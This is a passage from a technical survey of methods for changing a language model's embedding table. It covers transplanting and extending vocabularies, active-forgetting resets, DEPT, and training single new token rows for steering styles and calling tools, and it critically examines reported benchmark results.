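Swapping 50 rows did about as well as swapping all of them, differing by one question in the first column and two in the second. But the standard errors are about 2.5 and 2 points, and the slightly lower scores from swapping no rows are within that margin of error. The evidence that the swap matters is stronger for Qwen3 0.6B, where replacing the whole table raised the score on questions alone from 11.8% to 25.4%. Bhushan and colleagues report no 50-row version for that model.

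The result is plausible, because the rows that differ most are often those for tokens that only instruction training uses, such as the marker that opens an instruction. It doesn't apply to a new tokenizer, which needs thousands of rows that aren't in the old table. Bhushan and colleagues still recommend swapping the whole table, because this takes no extra computation and avoids mixing rows from two models.

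### When the body needs training too

Smith and colleagues at Liquid AI ran the largest of these tests. Their model has 8.3 billion parameters, uses 1.5 billion of them for each token, and ties its input and output matrices. They extended the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000 and kept nearly all the old tokens, so their task was easier than a full replacement.

The old tokenizer built its vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of shorter tokens. The team continued this merging on text in many languages, so every new token splits exactly into old ones. They copied 63,151 embedding rows and initialized each of the other 61,866 as the average of the rows for its token's pieces. They trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 400 billion.

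| Test | Original | After the change of tokenizer | After training the new rows | After training the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Multiple choice in Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Multiple choice in Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Multiple choice in Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |

Training the new rows recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 points lost on the eight benchmarks after the change. At this stage, scores in Hindi and Vietnamese, two of the languages that motivated the change, were only two or three points above the original model's. Most of their gain came after the team unfroze the body. Some of it may come from the 400 billion tokens of additional training rather than the new tokenizer, since no comparison model received the same training with the old one.

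Smith and colleagues also tried training the copied rows along with the new ones while the body stayed frozen. Accuracy on MMLU was 61.3% either way, but training the copied rows lowered the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 49.4% to 27.6%, and on the programming test HumanEval+ from 43.9% to 1.8%. The model had begun to repeat itself. They think the copied rows already matched the frozen body and that training disrupted this match, which also changed the output scores because of the tied weights.

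The early success of Artetxe and colleagues, who relearned every row, appears to conflict with this, but their tests only covered classifying sentences and picking out part of a text, so they wouldn't have revealed a failure in writing. The same problem can return when the body is also trained. When Smith and colleagues trained the whole model on mostly English text, its MATH500 score fell to 27.0%, compared with 61.8% for a balanced mixture, while its MMLU score barely changed. A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor check on a new embedding table for a model that has to write.

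*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) offers some evidence about which parts of the body need to change. It compares adapters trained on English and on a target language by gradually blending one into the other and checking whether errors increase along the way. On a mathematics test, adapting either the early or the middle layers to the target language removed this increase for most pairs, while adapting the final layers helped least. Some language-specific processing therefore seems to happen in the layers just above the embedding table, which is a reason to train those layers first when new rows alone aren't enough.

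## Training a body that works with new embeddings

Ordinary pretraining fits a body to one embedding table, so a new table often works badly with that body. A developer can instead change the table during pretraining, so that the body has to work with many tables. Chen and colleagues do this by erasing the embeddings at regular intervals, a method they call active forgetting. Another method, DEPT, trains one body with several tables.

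### Erasing the table every 1,000 updates

Chen and colleagues pretrained two versions of RoBERTa-base, the 12-layer fill-in-the-blank model, on English text. Each version had 125,000 updates, where one update adjusts the parameters after a batch of 2,048 text samples. The first version had ordinary training. For the second, the training program carried out a reset after every K = 1,000 updates:

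1. It overwrites all the token embeddings with small random numbers.
2. It clears the optimiser's records for the embeddings. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and it keeps running averages of past gradients. Averages left over from the erased vectors would push the new ones in useless directions.
3. It restarts the learning-rate schedule for the embeddings. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment and shrinks during the run, so late in training it would be too small for a table that is starting again.
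4. It leaves the body alone, together with the body's own optimiser records and schedule, and training continues.

The body therefore trains with about 125 different embedding tables, each for 1,000 updates. The later thesis chapter by Chen and colleagues describes the overhead of the resets as insignificant.

Each reset makes the prediction error spike, because the body receives random vectors that carry no information about the tokens. The error falls as training moves the new rows towards vectors that the body can use. The body also changes during each recovery, and it keeps those changes when the table is next reset. Chen and colleagues compare this to meta-learning, in which a network trains on many short learning problems so that it can solve the next one quickly.

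Training depends on the interval K between resets. With K = 100, the error stayed at about 11 throughout because the body had too little time between resets to learn anything useful. With K = 5,000, training eventually diverged, meaning the error stopped recovering. The team tried only these two values and 1,000, so a better interval may exist.

### Results with five million tokens per language

The team tested the two models with the four-step procedure of Artetxe and colleagues, in which the engineer relearns the embedding table on text in the new language and tunes the body on English examples. For each new language, they used only 5 million tokens of text from a collection that has 345 million tokens of Swahili and 34.9 billion of Russian.

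The table below gives accuracy for XNLI, the test on pairs of sentences, and F1 for XQuAD and MLQA, which both test finding answers in a paragraph. The averages leave out English.

| Test | Ordinary pretraining | With resets | Difference in points | Published relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 14 languages | 53.3 | 62.7 | +9.4 | 21.2% |
| MLQA, 6 languages | 34.3 | 43.4 | +9.1 | 33.8% |
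| XQuAD, 10 languages | 36.1 | 49.0 | +12.9 | 60.9% |
| XNLI, English | 86.1 | 85.1 | −1.0 | −1.2% |
| MLQA, English | 78.9 | 78.3 | −0.6 | −0.8% |

The "21.2%" for XNLI is an average relative gain, not a gain in percentage points. Chen and colleagues divided each language's gain by its original score, then averaged the 14 results. Calculating the relative gain from the two averages in the table instead gives 17.6%.

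Averaging relative gains gives a lot of weight to languages with low original scores. On XQuAD, Turkish rose from 13.0 to 41.4, a gain of 218.8%, while Spanish rose from 57.7 to 64.6, a gain of 12.0%. Without Turkish and Thai, the average relative gain on XQuAD would be about 30% instead of 60.9%. Relative gains can also understate an improvement. On XNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%, the average lead over guessing grew by almost half, from 20.0 to 29.4 points.

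Languages unlike English gained the most. On XNLI, accuracy rose from 35.3%, barely better than guessing, to 59.7% in Thai, and from 41.2% to 59.5% in Arabic. German gained only 6.3 points, and Vietnamese fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The team suggests that Vietnamese and Swahili benefited less because they share the Latin alphabet with English. But Turkish also uses that alphabet and gained 13.8 points, so the alphabet can't be the whole explanation.

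The resets also made adaptation much faster. After 5,000 of the 125,000 updates used to relearn an embedding table, the model with resets averaged 57.8% accuracy on XNLI, while the ordinary model averaged 37.2%. The speed is useful because relearning the table took 24 to 36 hours on 32 processors, about as long as pretraining the whole model.

More text still helps more than resets do. Chen and colleagues cite an average of about 67% for the ordinary procedure with 569 million tokens per language, about four points above their own result with resets and 5 million tokens. Resets are therefore mainly useful for languages with little text, or when a long adaptation is impractical.

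A separate experiment with Thai compared resets with multilingual pretraining. The English model pretrained with resets scored 59.7% on XNLI after the team relearned its table on 5 million tokens of Thai. A model of the same size, pretrained on 100 languages without resets, scored 60.0% when the team kept its table and tuned the whole model on English examples. Its pretraining included 720 million tokens of Thai, although its total pretraining text was only a sixth the size of the English model's. When the team relearned the multilingual model's table on 5 million tokens of Thai, it scored 49.4% if pretrained without resets and 55.0% if pretrained with them, so resets also helped a body already trained on some Thai.

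The benefit depends on relearning the embedding table. When the team instead tuned the models on 6,700 labelled examples in Arabic, accuracy was 32.8% after ordinary pretraining and 34.2% after pretraining with resets, both about as good as guessing. The published tables don't include repeated runs, so small differences such as the one-point drop in English could be chance.

### Why resets might help

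Chen and colleagues argue that a normally trained body comes to rely on shortcuts that work only with the embeddings it trained with, and that a small sample of text isn't enough to fit new embeddings to those shortcuts. In their account, resets keep destroying the shortcuts, so the body has to learn more abstract reasoning, which should also suit other languages. They also suggest that the repeated recoveries move the body's parameters to a region where the body works easily with new embeddings and encourages large updates to them.

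The experiments show that the model trained with resets adapts faster and needs less text, as these explanations predict, but they don't test the explanations themselves. The team didn't look for shortcuts in the ordinary body, measure how abstract the reasoning was in the body trained with resets, or report the size of the embedding updates. They also leave for future work another possible cause, that resets lead to a solution where small changes in the parameters do less harm.

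A simpler explanation also fits these results. The body may only have learned to work with poor embeddings, because it spent much of its training with tables that were still recovering from resets. A table learned from 5 million tokens is also poor, so such a body would do better with it even if its reasoning were no more abstract. Training with random noise on the embeddings instead of resets would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues propose gradual noise as a variant but didn't try it.

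### A test on models that write text

In *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer* (2024), Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram tried resets on text-generating models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The EMNLP conference published the work in 2025 as *Improving Cross Lingual Transfer by Pretraining with Active Forgetting*. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

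They pretrained each model on Wikipedia in 12 languages for 150,000 steps, with a reset every 10,000 steps except at the end. The 14 resets were far fewer than in the RoBERTa experiment. The adaptation was also milder, because they added 16,000 tokens for 14 new languages to the original 32,000 instead of replacing the table. They froze the body and the old input rows, and trained the new input rows and a completely new output head. They then tuned each model to follow instructions, using only English examples.

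The results are clearest for perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 25 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table shows the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

| Languages | Ordinary, not adapted | Ordinary, adapted | With resets, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pretraining languages | 20.9 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
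| 14 added languages | 26.3 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| Other languages | 28.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two adapted models, because perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer and these two share one. The model trained with resets had 4% lower perplexity on the added languages and 8% lower perplexity on languages absent from both training stages. Adaptation made the ordinary model worse on these unseen languages, even though its body and old input rows stayed the same, but it did not harm the model with resets. The likely cause of the harm is the new output head, which scores tokens in every language but was trained only on text in the 14 added ones.

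Translation from English showed a similar pattern. BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.241 to 0.163 on the 12 pretraining languages when the team adapted the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model. The adapted model with resets scored 0.240.

The results on other tasks are much weaker evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues report that resets gave the best results on six out of seven tasks. They publish detailed scores for six tasks, and at the largest size the model with resets has the best overall score on only four of them. On MLQA it did worse than the ordinary unadapted model at three of the four sizes. On Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers, its overall score was 23.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. On XCOPA, which has two possible answers, it scored 30.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests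 that the models often failed to give an answer in the required form, so a better score may only mean that they failed less often.

They attribute the gains to better internal representations, because the vectors in models with resets varied more with context. But at 2.8 billion parameters this difference almost disappeared (the similarity scores were 0.505 with resets and 0.507 without), while the advantage in perplexity remained. The study also doesn't report results for models with resets before adaptation, so it can't show how much the resets themselves reduce performance on the original languages.

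### DEPT: one body with several tables

Resets give the body a series of tables, one after another. DEPT, which stands for decoupled embeddings for pre-training, can give it several at the same time. Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024), in *DEPT*, treat each language or type of text as a separate data source. The method repeats three steps:

1. Choose some of the data sources at random, for example three languages out of eight.
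2. Give each chosen source a copy of the current body. Train each copy for 500 steps on that source's text only, together with an embedding table.
3. Average the trained copies, parameter by parameter. The average is the shared body for the next round.

If θₖ is the body after training on source k, and n is the number of sources used, the new shared body is θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) / n. DEPT has three variants, which differ in how they treat the tables.

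| Variant | Table used for each source | What DEPT averages | What stays with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOB | The full shared table | The body and the full table | Only the text |
| TRIM | The shared rows for tokens that occur in the source | The body and these rows | Only the text |
| SPEC | Its own table, random at the start | The body | The whole table |

In TRIM, DEPT averages each row only over the sources that contain the token. The saving can be large, since a collection of mathematics problems in the experiments used just 11,090 of the 50,257 tokens. In SPEC, each source can have its own tokenizer. The models tie their weights, so the output head is also specific to each source under SPEC. Two organisations could therefore train a shared body without showing each other their texts, vocabularies or embeddings.

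Ordinary training on several machines combines their results at every step, which in a 12-layer multilingual model means exchanging 278 million parameters each time. GLOB exchanges the same number once every 500 steps, or an average of 0.56 million per step. SPEC also leaves the embedding tables out of the exchange, which lowers the average by about two-thirds, to 0.17 million. Most of the total reduction therefore comes from exchanging less often. In a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, SPEC with small separate vocabularies cut communication by a factor of about 700 and memory by 24%. Iacob and colleagues estimate that DEPT would shorten training at the billion-parameter scale by a third over a 10-gigabit connection, but machines with very fast links would gain little.

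### How good the shared body is

SPEC doesn't produce an embedding table that covers all the sources, so Iacob and colleagues compared the bodies by giving each model a new random table with a common vocabulary and continuing training for another 15 to 19% of the original steps. They don't describe freezing the body in this phase, so this test is easier than the one with RoBERTa, where only the table could change.

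The table below shows average perplexities. The Pile is a collection of mainly English texts, and the model trained on it has 24 layers. The multilingual models have 12 layers and were trained on eight languages. The unseen languages are Greek, Hindi and German. The first row gives the best ordinary model in each column.

| Pretraining | The Pile, new table | Eight languages, new table | Unseen languages, new table | Eight languages, table kept |
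|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.9 | 54.9 | 2,176 | 34.6 |
| Active forgetting | – | 60.7 | 1,860 | – |
| GLOB | 31.6 | 45.4 | 1,515 | 32.4 |
| TRIM | 33.3 | 46.4 | 1,675 | 33.7 |
| SPEC | 32.7 | 46.9 | 1,452 | – |

All three variants worked better with a new table than ordinarily pretrained models did. They also adapted fastest when trained further on Swahili, Hindi or German alone. The models are still almost useless in unseen languages, since a perplexity of 1,452 is extremely high.

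GLOB, which shares one table among all sources, did about as well as SPEC, and slightly better on the eight training languages, so most of DEPT's improvement seems to come from training copies separately and averaging them. Iacob and colleagues argue that GLOB also separates the tables to some extent, because only the tokens of one source affect a copy during its 500 steps. They also found that averaging kept training stable, while they had to lower the ordinary models' learning rates to stop them from diverging, which may explain part of the difference. SPEC does show that a body can train without any shared embeddings with very little loss of quality.

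In this comparison, active forgetting beat ordinary pretraining on the unseen languages but did worse on the eight training languages, and it didn't beat the best ordinary model on any of four English language tasks. Iacob and colleagues reset the embedding table every 500 steps in a run of only 5,000 steps on the multilingual data, so the body had little time to benefit. The result suggests that the gains with RoBERTa depend on training length and the reset interval.

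The only published result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is a plot of its training. In it, a language that joined late reached a perplexity close to that of the others within one or two rounds. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model of that size.

### What a general body gives up

A body that works with many embedding tables can't fit any one of them as closely as a body trained for that table alone. How much this hurts performance depends on whether the model keeps its table.

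Iacob and colleagues measured it by training separate models on one source each, with as much text from that source as DEPT had used. They then continued training all models on the full mixture, once with their own embeddings and once with new random ones. The table gives perplexities on the source that the single-source model was first trained on.

| Text | One source, table kept | GLOB, table kept | One source, new table | GLOB, new table |
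|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.6 | 22.4 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
| Legal texts | 10.1 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 17.3 |
| Italian | 24.4 | 39.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| Swahili | 17.8 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 35.2 |

The single-source models did better than GLOB on their own texts as long as they kept their embedding tables. The exception was the English model in the multilingual data, which had a perplexity of 86.2 on English, compared with 40.5 for GLOB. It also did extremely badly on every other language, so its training probably went wrong. With new tables, the single-source models lost their advantage completely, so the specialisation was either in the table or in how closely the table and the body matched. The single-source models also did worse than GLOB on other texts. With its own table, the Italian model had an average perplexity of 48.2 over the eight languages, compared with 32.4 for GLOB.

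SPEC combines a general body with a specific embedding table for each source, which might give the advantages of both. The most useful comparison would be between this combination and a model trained on a single source, but it is missing. In every results table that compares SPEC with other models, SPEC uses a new shared embedding table. The training plot for the 1.3-billion-parameter model does show perplexities with each source's own embedding table, but it includes no single-source model for comparison.

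A comparison with Pythia shows how much a model's performance can depend on its embedding table. Pythia 410M trained on at least ten times as much text as the DEPT models. With new random tables, its average perplexity on The Pile was 30.3, only slightly better than the best DEPT model's 31.2. With their original tables, Pythia reached 10.9 and the best DEPT model 21.1. Iacob and colleagues conclude that the extra text mainly improved Pythia's embeddings. It may also have improved the body in ways that only work with those embeddings, and a test with a new table would not detect that improvement.

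In the RoBERTa experiment, resets lowered accuracy on English XNLI by one point and F1 on English MLQA by 0.6 points, which looks small by comparison. These scores may not capture all of the loss, however. A rare word appears only a few times between two resets, so its embedding has little chance to become accurate, and neither test measures performance on rare words separately.

The choice depends on how often the embedding table will change. Frequent changes of language or tokenizer would probably justify a small loss on the original text, especially if new text is scarce. These methods offer less if the table won't change. GLOB still improved the average over the eight languages from 34.6 to 32.4 with the table kept, but it was slightly worse than the best ordinary model on the unseen languages (965 compared with 943).

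### Whether single facts become easier to edit

Chen and colleagues suggest that resets could also make a model's facts easier to change, as they are in a knowledge graph. They don't test this with edits, and neither do Aggarwal and colleagues or Iacob and colleagues.

The language results can't replace such a test. XNLI, MLQA and XQuAD all supply the text needed to answer, so a model can score well without remembering that Ada Brandt works for Siemens. Relearning an embedding table also takes millions of tokens and changes every row, whereas a factual edit should change one association and leave others, such as Jonas Weber's employer, unchanged.

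The effect could go either way. Each reset erases what the table has learned, so information can last through pretraining only if the body holds it. Resets might therefore move facts into the body, where edits are harder to confine. They might also weaken the model's knowledge of particular people and places, because the body has to recognise each name again through newly learned vectors. Neither method gives the table more room for facts, whereas models with larger lookup tables do.

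A fairly simple direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, one with resets and one without. Researchers could check that both know the same facts, make the same edits in each, and compare the edits' efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

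## Adding or changing single tokens while the body stays frozen

Resets and DEPT prepare a body for changing the whole embedding table. An engineer who only wants to add one word for the model to read can keep the ordinary body and train just that word's row, which leaves prompts without the word unaffected.

### The procedure

1. Add the token to the tokenizer and a row to the input table.
2. Choose a starting vector for the row.
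3. Write training examples, which are prompts that contain the new word, each with an answer that shows what the word should mean.
4. Run the model on the examples, pass the prediction error back through the frozen body, and adjust only the new row.
5. Test the word on new questions and in new wordings.

To change an existing token, the engineer starts from its current row and keeps a copy, so that restoring the copy undoes the change.

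If e is the new row, x a prompt with the new word in it and y the wanted answer, training looks for the e that minimises

L(e) = −average of log p(y | x; e)

over all the examples. In a model of width 4,096, this means adjusting 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 if the token also gets its own output row.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared training a new row with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the body's matrices. On Mistral 7B, which has a width of 4,096, a new row has 4,096 parameters, while the paper's LoRA runs trained 3,407,872, or 832 times as many. The saving in time was much smaller, because both methods have to run the whole body forwards and backwards. One pass through the examples for short answers took 50 minutes for the new row and 80 minutes for LoRA.

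Researchers often set the starting vector by copying the row of a common word that has little to do with the new meaning. Park and colleagues used "general", and Africa and Holmes used "thing". *CoLLEGe* (2024) avoids training each word separately by using a second network, which reads a few sentences with the new word hidden and computes an input row and an output row from them.

### New words for styles and behaviours

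Hewitt and colleagues proposed such new words to let people refer to concepts that ordinary language has no words for, and called the method neologism learning. In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B seven simple concepts, with one new word for each. A stronger model wrote three answers in the wanted style to each of 700 questions. Each training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.

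They tested the words on 100 other questions and measured how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and the training answers each word closed:

(result with the new word − original result) / (result for the training answers − original result).

The last three columns of the table below show this percentage for the new word and for two kinds of description the model gave of it. Another language model scored flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10.

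| Concept | Original result | Training answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
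| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. They depended partly on the loss. With the simple objective above, the average was 70%, and the word for frequent use of "like" closed only 30% of the gap. The 92% came from a loss that also uses a rejected answer y⁻, here the model's default answer to the question. If Δ(y) is the change in log p(y | x) relative to the model before training, this loss is

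−log σ(β(Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻))) − log σ(βΔ(y⁺)),

where y⁺ is the wanted answer, β a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Its first term favours the wanted answer over the rejected one, and its second term keeps the wanted answer from becoming less likely in absolute terms.

In Gemma, averaged over five of the concepts, training a row closed 101% of the gap, while putting ten examples in the prompt closed 46%. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96% with such examples, so the advantage of training may be limited to small models.

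A plain English instruction nearly matched a new word on one concept and beat it on another. Park and colleagues trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap, and the instruction used to produce the training data closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. LoRA did worse than the new words on both concepts, but its runs often repeated the same sentences until they hit the length limit, and Park and colleagues didn't look for better settings.

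A new token is more useful when the model understands the English term poorly. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tested this with "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. They trained an embedding row for Llama 3.1 8B on eight definitions of recasting, with the new token in place of the term, and used no example lessons. On 215 sentences with mistakes, the model recast 62% when the prompt contained the new token. When the prompt contained the word "recasting" instead, it recast 17% and mostly corrected the pupil openly.

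Putting all eight definitions into the prompt raised the rate to 94%, but the model also "corrected" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% with the new token. The prompt also told the model to ask a follow-up question. It did so in only 63% of its replies when given the definitions, but still did so in 98% with the new token.

### How the model describes its new words

Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to describe what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

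When asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave a list that included "lack". It also wrongly described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". But asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

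Most synonyms had weaker effects, and many seem to reflect the starting vector. The row for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The row for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". In these cases Gemma was probably describing the word the row started from, even though training had changed the row's effect on answers.

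The long descriptions did better, closing 83% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into an instruction. Each question also asked for an answer in the new style, so Gemini could have recognised flattery from flattering replies even if Gemma had described the word badly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word that produces "like".

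### Using several new words together

Separately trained words can interfere with each other. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the child-friendly word closed only 23.4% of its gap, compared with 69.2% when it was used alone.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained tokens for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish or in 50 to 70 words, and an additional token to combine them. They trained each behaviour's embedding row to make the frozen model's predictions match those it makes when given the instruction in English. They then froze these rows and trained a row for the "and" token on pairs of behaviours, with a penalty that kept it perpendicular to the behaviour rows.

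The table shows how often Qwen3 8B satisfied every requirement in combinations that the training of the "and" token had not included.

| Prompt | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the trained "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
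| Trained tokens and English instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The trained "and" clearly helped, but it did not beat English instructions in every model. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, the tokens alone did slightly worse than instructions. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone on these combinations in all seven models of the main comparison, though sometimes by only 0.3 points.

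### Tokens that call tools

A new output row lets a model write a token that a program treats as a command. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, gave each tool, such as a function that squares a number, its own row in the output head. At each step the tools compete with ordinary words, and the model's probabilities are

softmax([W; T] · h),

where W holds the ordinary output rows, T the tool rows and h the final vector. Softmax is the usual conversion of scores into probabilities.

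If the model generates the "square" token while calculating an area, the program pauses generation and prompts the model with a few example calls to the square tool. The model completes the call with the number 16, the program calculates 256 and inserts it into the text, and the model continues from there. The model receives the result as text and never receives the tool token as input, so the token needs no row in the input embedding matrix.

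Training this way takes little compute. The final vector h doesn't depend on the tool rows, so the gradient never has to pass back through the body. But a tool row can only learn to pick out situations that the final vectors already distinguish.

The method solved 33% of 568 school mathematics problems with large numbers and four available tools, about the same as ReAct (32%), which demonstrates the tools in the prompt. With 13 tools, its lead was larger. It solved 73% of 68 one-step problems, compared with 57% for ReAct, and 15% of 60 multi-step problems, compared with 6%. It still failed on 51 of the 60 multi-step problems, so choosing the right tool was not enough to solve most of them.

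### Changing every output row at once

LM-Steer, from *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), changes a model's style, for example to make its text more positive. It replaces each row u of the output head with u + εWu, where W is a trained matrix and ε sets the strength and direction of the change. For a model of width 4,096, W has 16.8 million parameters.

The new score of a token is (u + εWu) · h, which equals u · (h + εWᵀh). Changing all output rows with one matrix W therefore has the same effect as changing the body's final vector h and leaving the rows alone. Although LM-Steer is written as an edit to token vectors, it acts like one more layer on top of the body.

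In the experiment with Qwen3 8B, Radevski and colleagues found that LM-Steer, when given two requirements, met both in only 13 to 18% of answers and often produced broken text. They point out that LM-Steer was designed for gradual preferences such as sentiment, so strict requirements on length or language are an unfavourable test.

### How prompt tuning differs

Prompt tuning also feeds trained vectors into a frozen body. The engineer places a fixed number of vectors in front of the embedded prompt and trains them on examples of a task. Twenty vectors of width 4,096 have 81,920 parameters. The vectors don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so nobody can put them in the middle of a sentence, negate them or ask the model what they mean. A new token that always came at the start of the prompt would be the same as prompt tuning with one vector.

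In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to perform operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each, and then froze it. They taught it a new operation with 20 vectors, and compared placing the vectors in front of the prompt with placing them where the operation's name would stand.

Both versions were almost perfect at combining the new operation with those in the training examples. When the test combined it with an operation missing from those examples, the vectors used as a name did better than those used as a prefix, and LoRA did worst. Both versions used the same number of vectors, so the gap between them probably came from where the vectors were placed in the prompt. Accuracy also depended on the choice of examples. For one of the operations, accuracy on pairs that included a missing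 operation averaged 36% when the examples showed the new operation only by itself, and 85% when they also combined it with up to two others.

These "names" are 20 rows long. In a test of different lengths, the model needed at least five rows to become almost perfect even on familiar combinations, and it did worse on unfamiliar ones with more than 20.

### What one row can teach

A new embedding row gives the body a new input but leaves the body's weights unchanged. The row can therefore select and combine computations the body can already perform, but it can't add new ones. Berthon and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar limit in prompt tuning, where a new task must not differ too much from what the model learned in pretraining.

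One of the two new operations turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, so 472 becomes 101. This can be done by combining two operations the body could already perform. Adding 1 to each digit turns 472 into 583, and then turning odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0 gives 101. The other new operation moves the last digit to the front, which is less obviously a combination of existing ones.

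*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) formally describes a new token as a weighted sum of existing embedding rows, with weights chosen so that the model makes the intended predictions. The weighted sum restricts the new token very little, because a table with 100,000 rows of 4,096 numbers can normally produce any vector of that width. The main restriction is that some input vector must make the frozen body give the intended predictions, and the formula assumes that such a vector exists.

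A test on hallucinations, answers that a model makes up, shows the limit in practice. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on 20 paragraphs defining "hallucination" and asked Llama 1,000 factual questions. When instructed not to generate what the token stands for, Llama gave fewer made-up answers (21.9%, down from 28.7%) but also fewer correct ones (17.6%, down from 25.1%). The share of attempted answers that were correct hardly changed. The trained row made the model decline more questions but didn't help it tell which of its answers were wrong, probably because the body didn't have this information in a usable form.

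### Learning new facts through a new token

Sastre and Rosá also tested facts directly by training one token on the Wikipedia article for the Eiffel Tower, which Llama had already learned about, and another on a 35-page invented article about the "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. They then tried each token with ten prompts.

With the Eiffel Tower token, the model named the right builder, wrote accurate summaries and solved analogies. With the Austral Tower token, it described a famous tower connected with Montevideo and could make jokes and comparisons about it. But it invented names, dates and heights that contradicted the article, and placed the tower sometimes in Montevideo and sometimes in Buenos Aires. The select-and-combine account predicts this difference, since the body already contained the facts about the real tower and the new row only had to point to them. However, ten prompts and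 one token per tower are a small test.

A single row can in some sense hold new information, so lack of space is not the explanation. Sastre and Rosá describe earlier work, partly their own, in which one trained vector made a frozen model reproduce a long text word for word, with up to 1,568 tokens in one case. But training a vector on a single text teaches the model to recite that text after the vector, and reciting "Ada Brandt works for Bosch" is easier than using the fact to answer a reworded question.

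Training more vectors doesn't remove the difficulty. *Novel-WD* (2024) taught models new facts with prefix tuning, which trains keys and values used in attention and so has more parameters than a single input embedding row. The paper reports diminishing returns beyond about ten facts.

Adding a new token for Ada Brandt that stores only the fact that she works for Bosch is a more modest goal than storing a 35-page article. It might succeed, and it would not change the model's answers to prompts about Jonas Weber. None of these experiments measured efficacy and generalisation for such an edit.

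### Where the method fails

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever appeared in its training text, so their embedding rows never became useful. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents ways to detect these under-trained tokens automatically. An engineer can train such a row with the procedure above, but shouldn't copy it as a starting vector for another token.

Rare words may have a milder form of the problem. Berthon and colleagues gave several open models three examples of a logical operation and then added its name. Adding "XOR" improved accuracy substantially, while adding "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in books, didn't help. They attribute this difference to how the tokens were trained. But the body was also trained on "XNOR" less often, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

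**Oversized vectors.** Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make new rows unusually long. A very long vector may outweigh the information that the layers add to it. *CoLLEGe* suggests that output rows grow because every training example contains the new token, which rewards a large vector that makes the token likely everywhere.

The usual remedy is to penalise the length of the embedding row. Hewitt and colleagues add 0.1 × max(‖e‖ − 1, 0) to the loss, where ‖e‖ is that length. Africa and Holmes instead penalise lengths above the median length of the model's existing rows, so the limit depends on the model.

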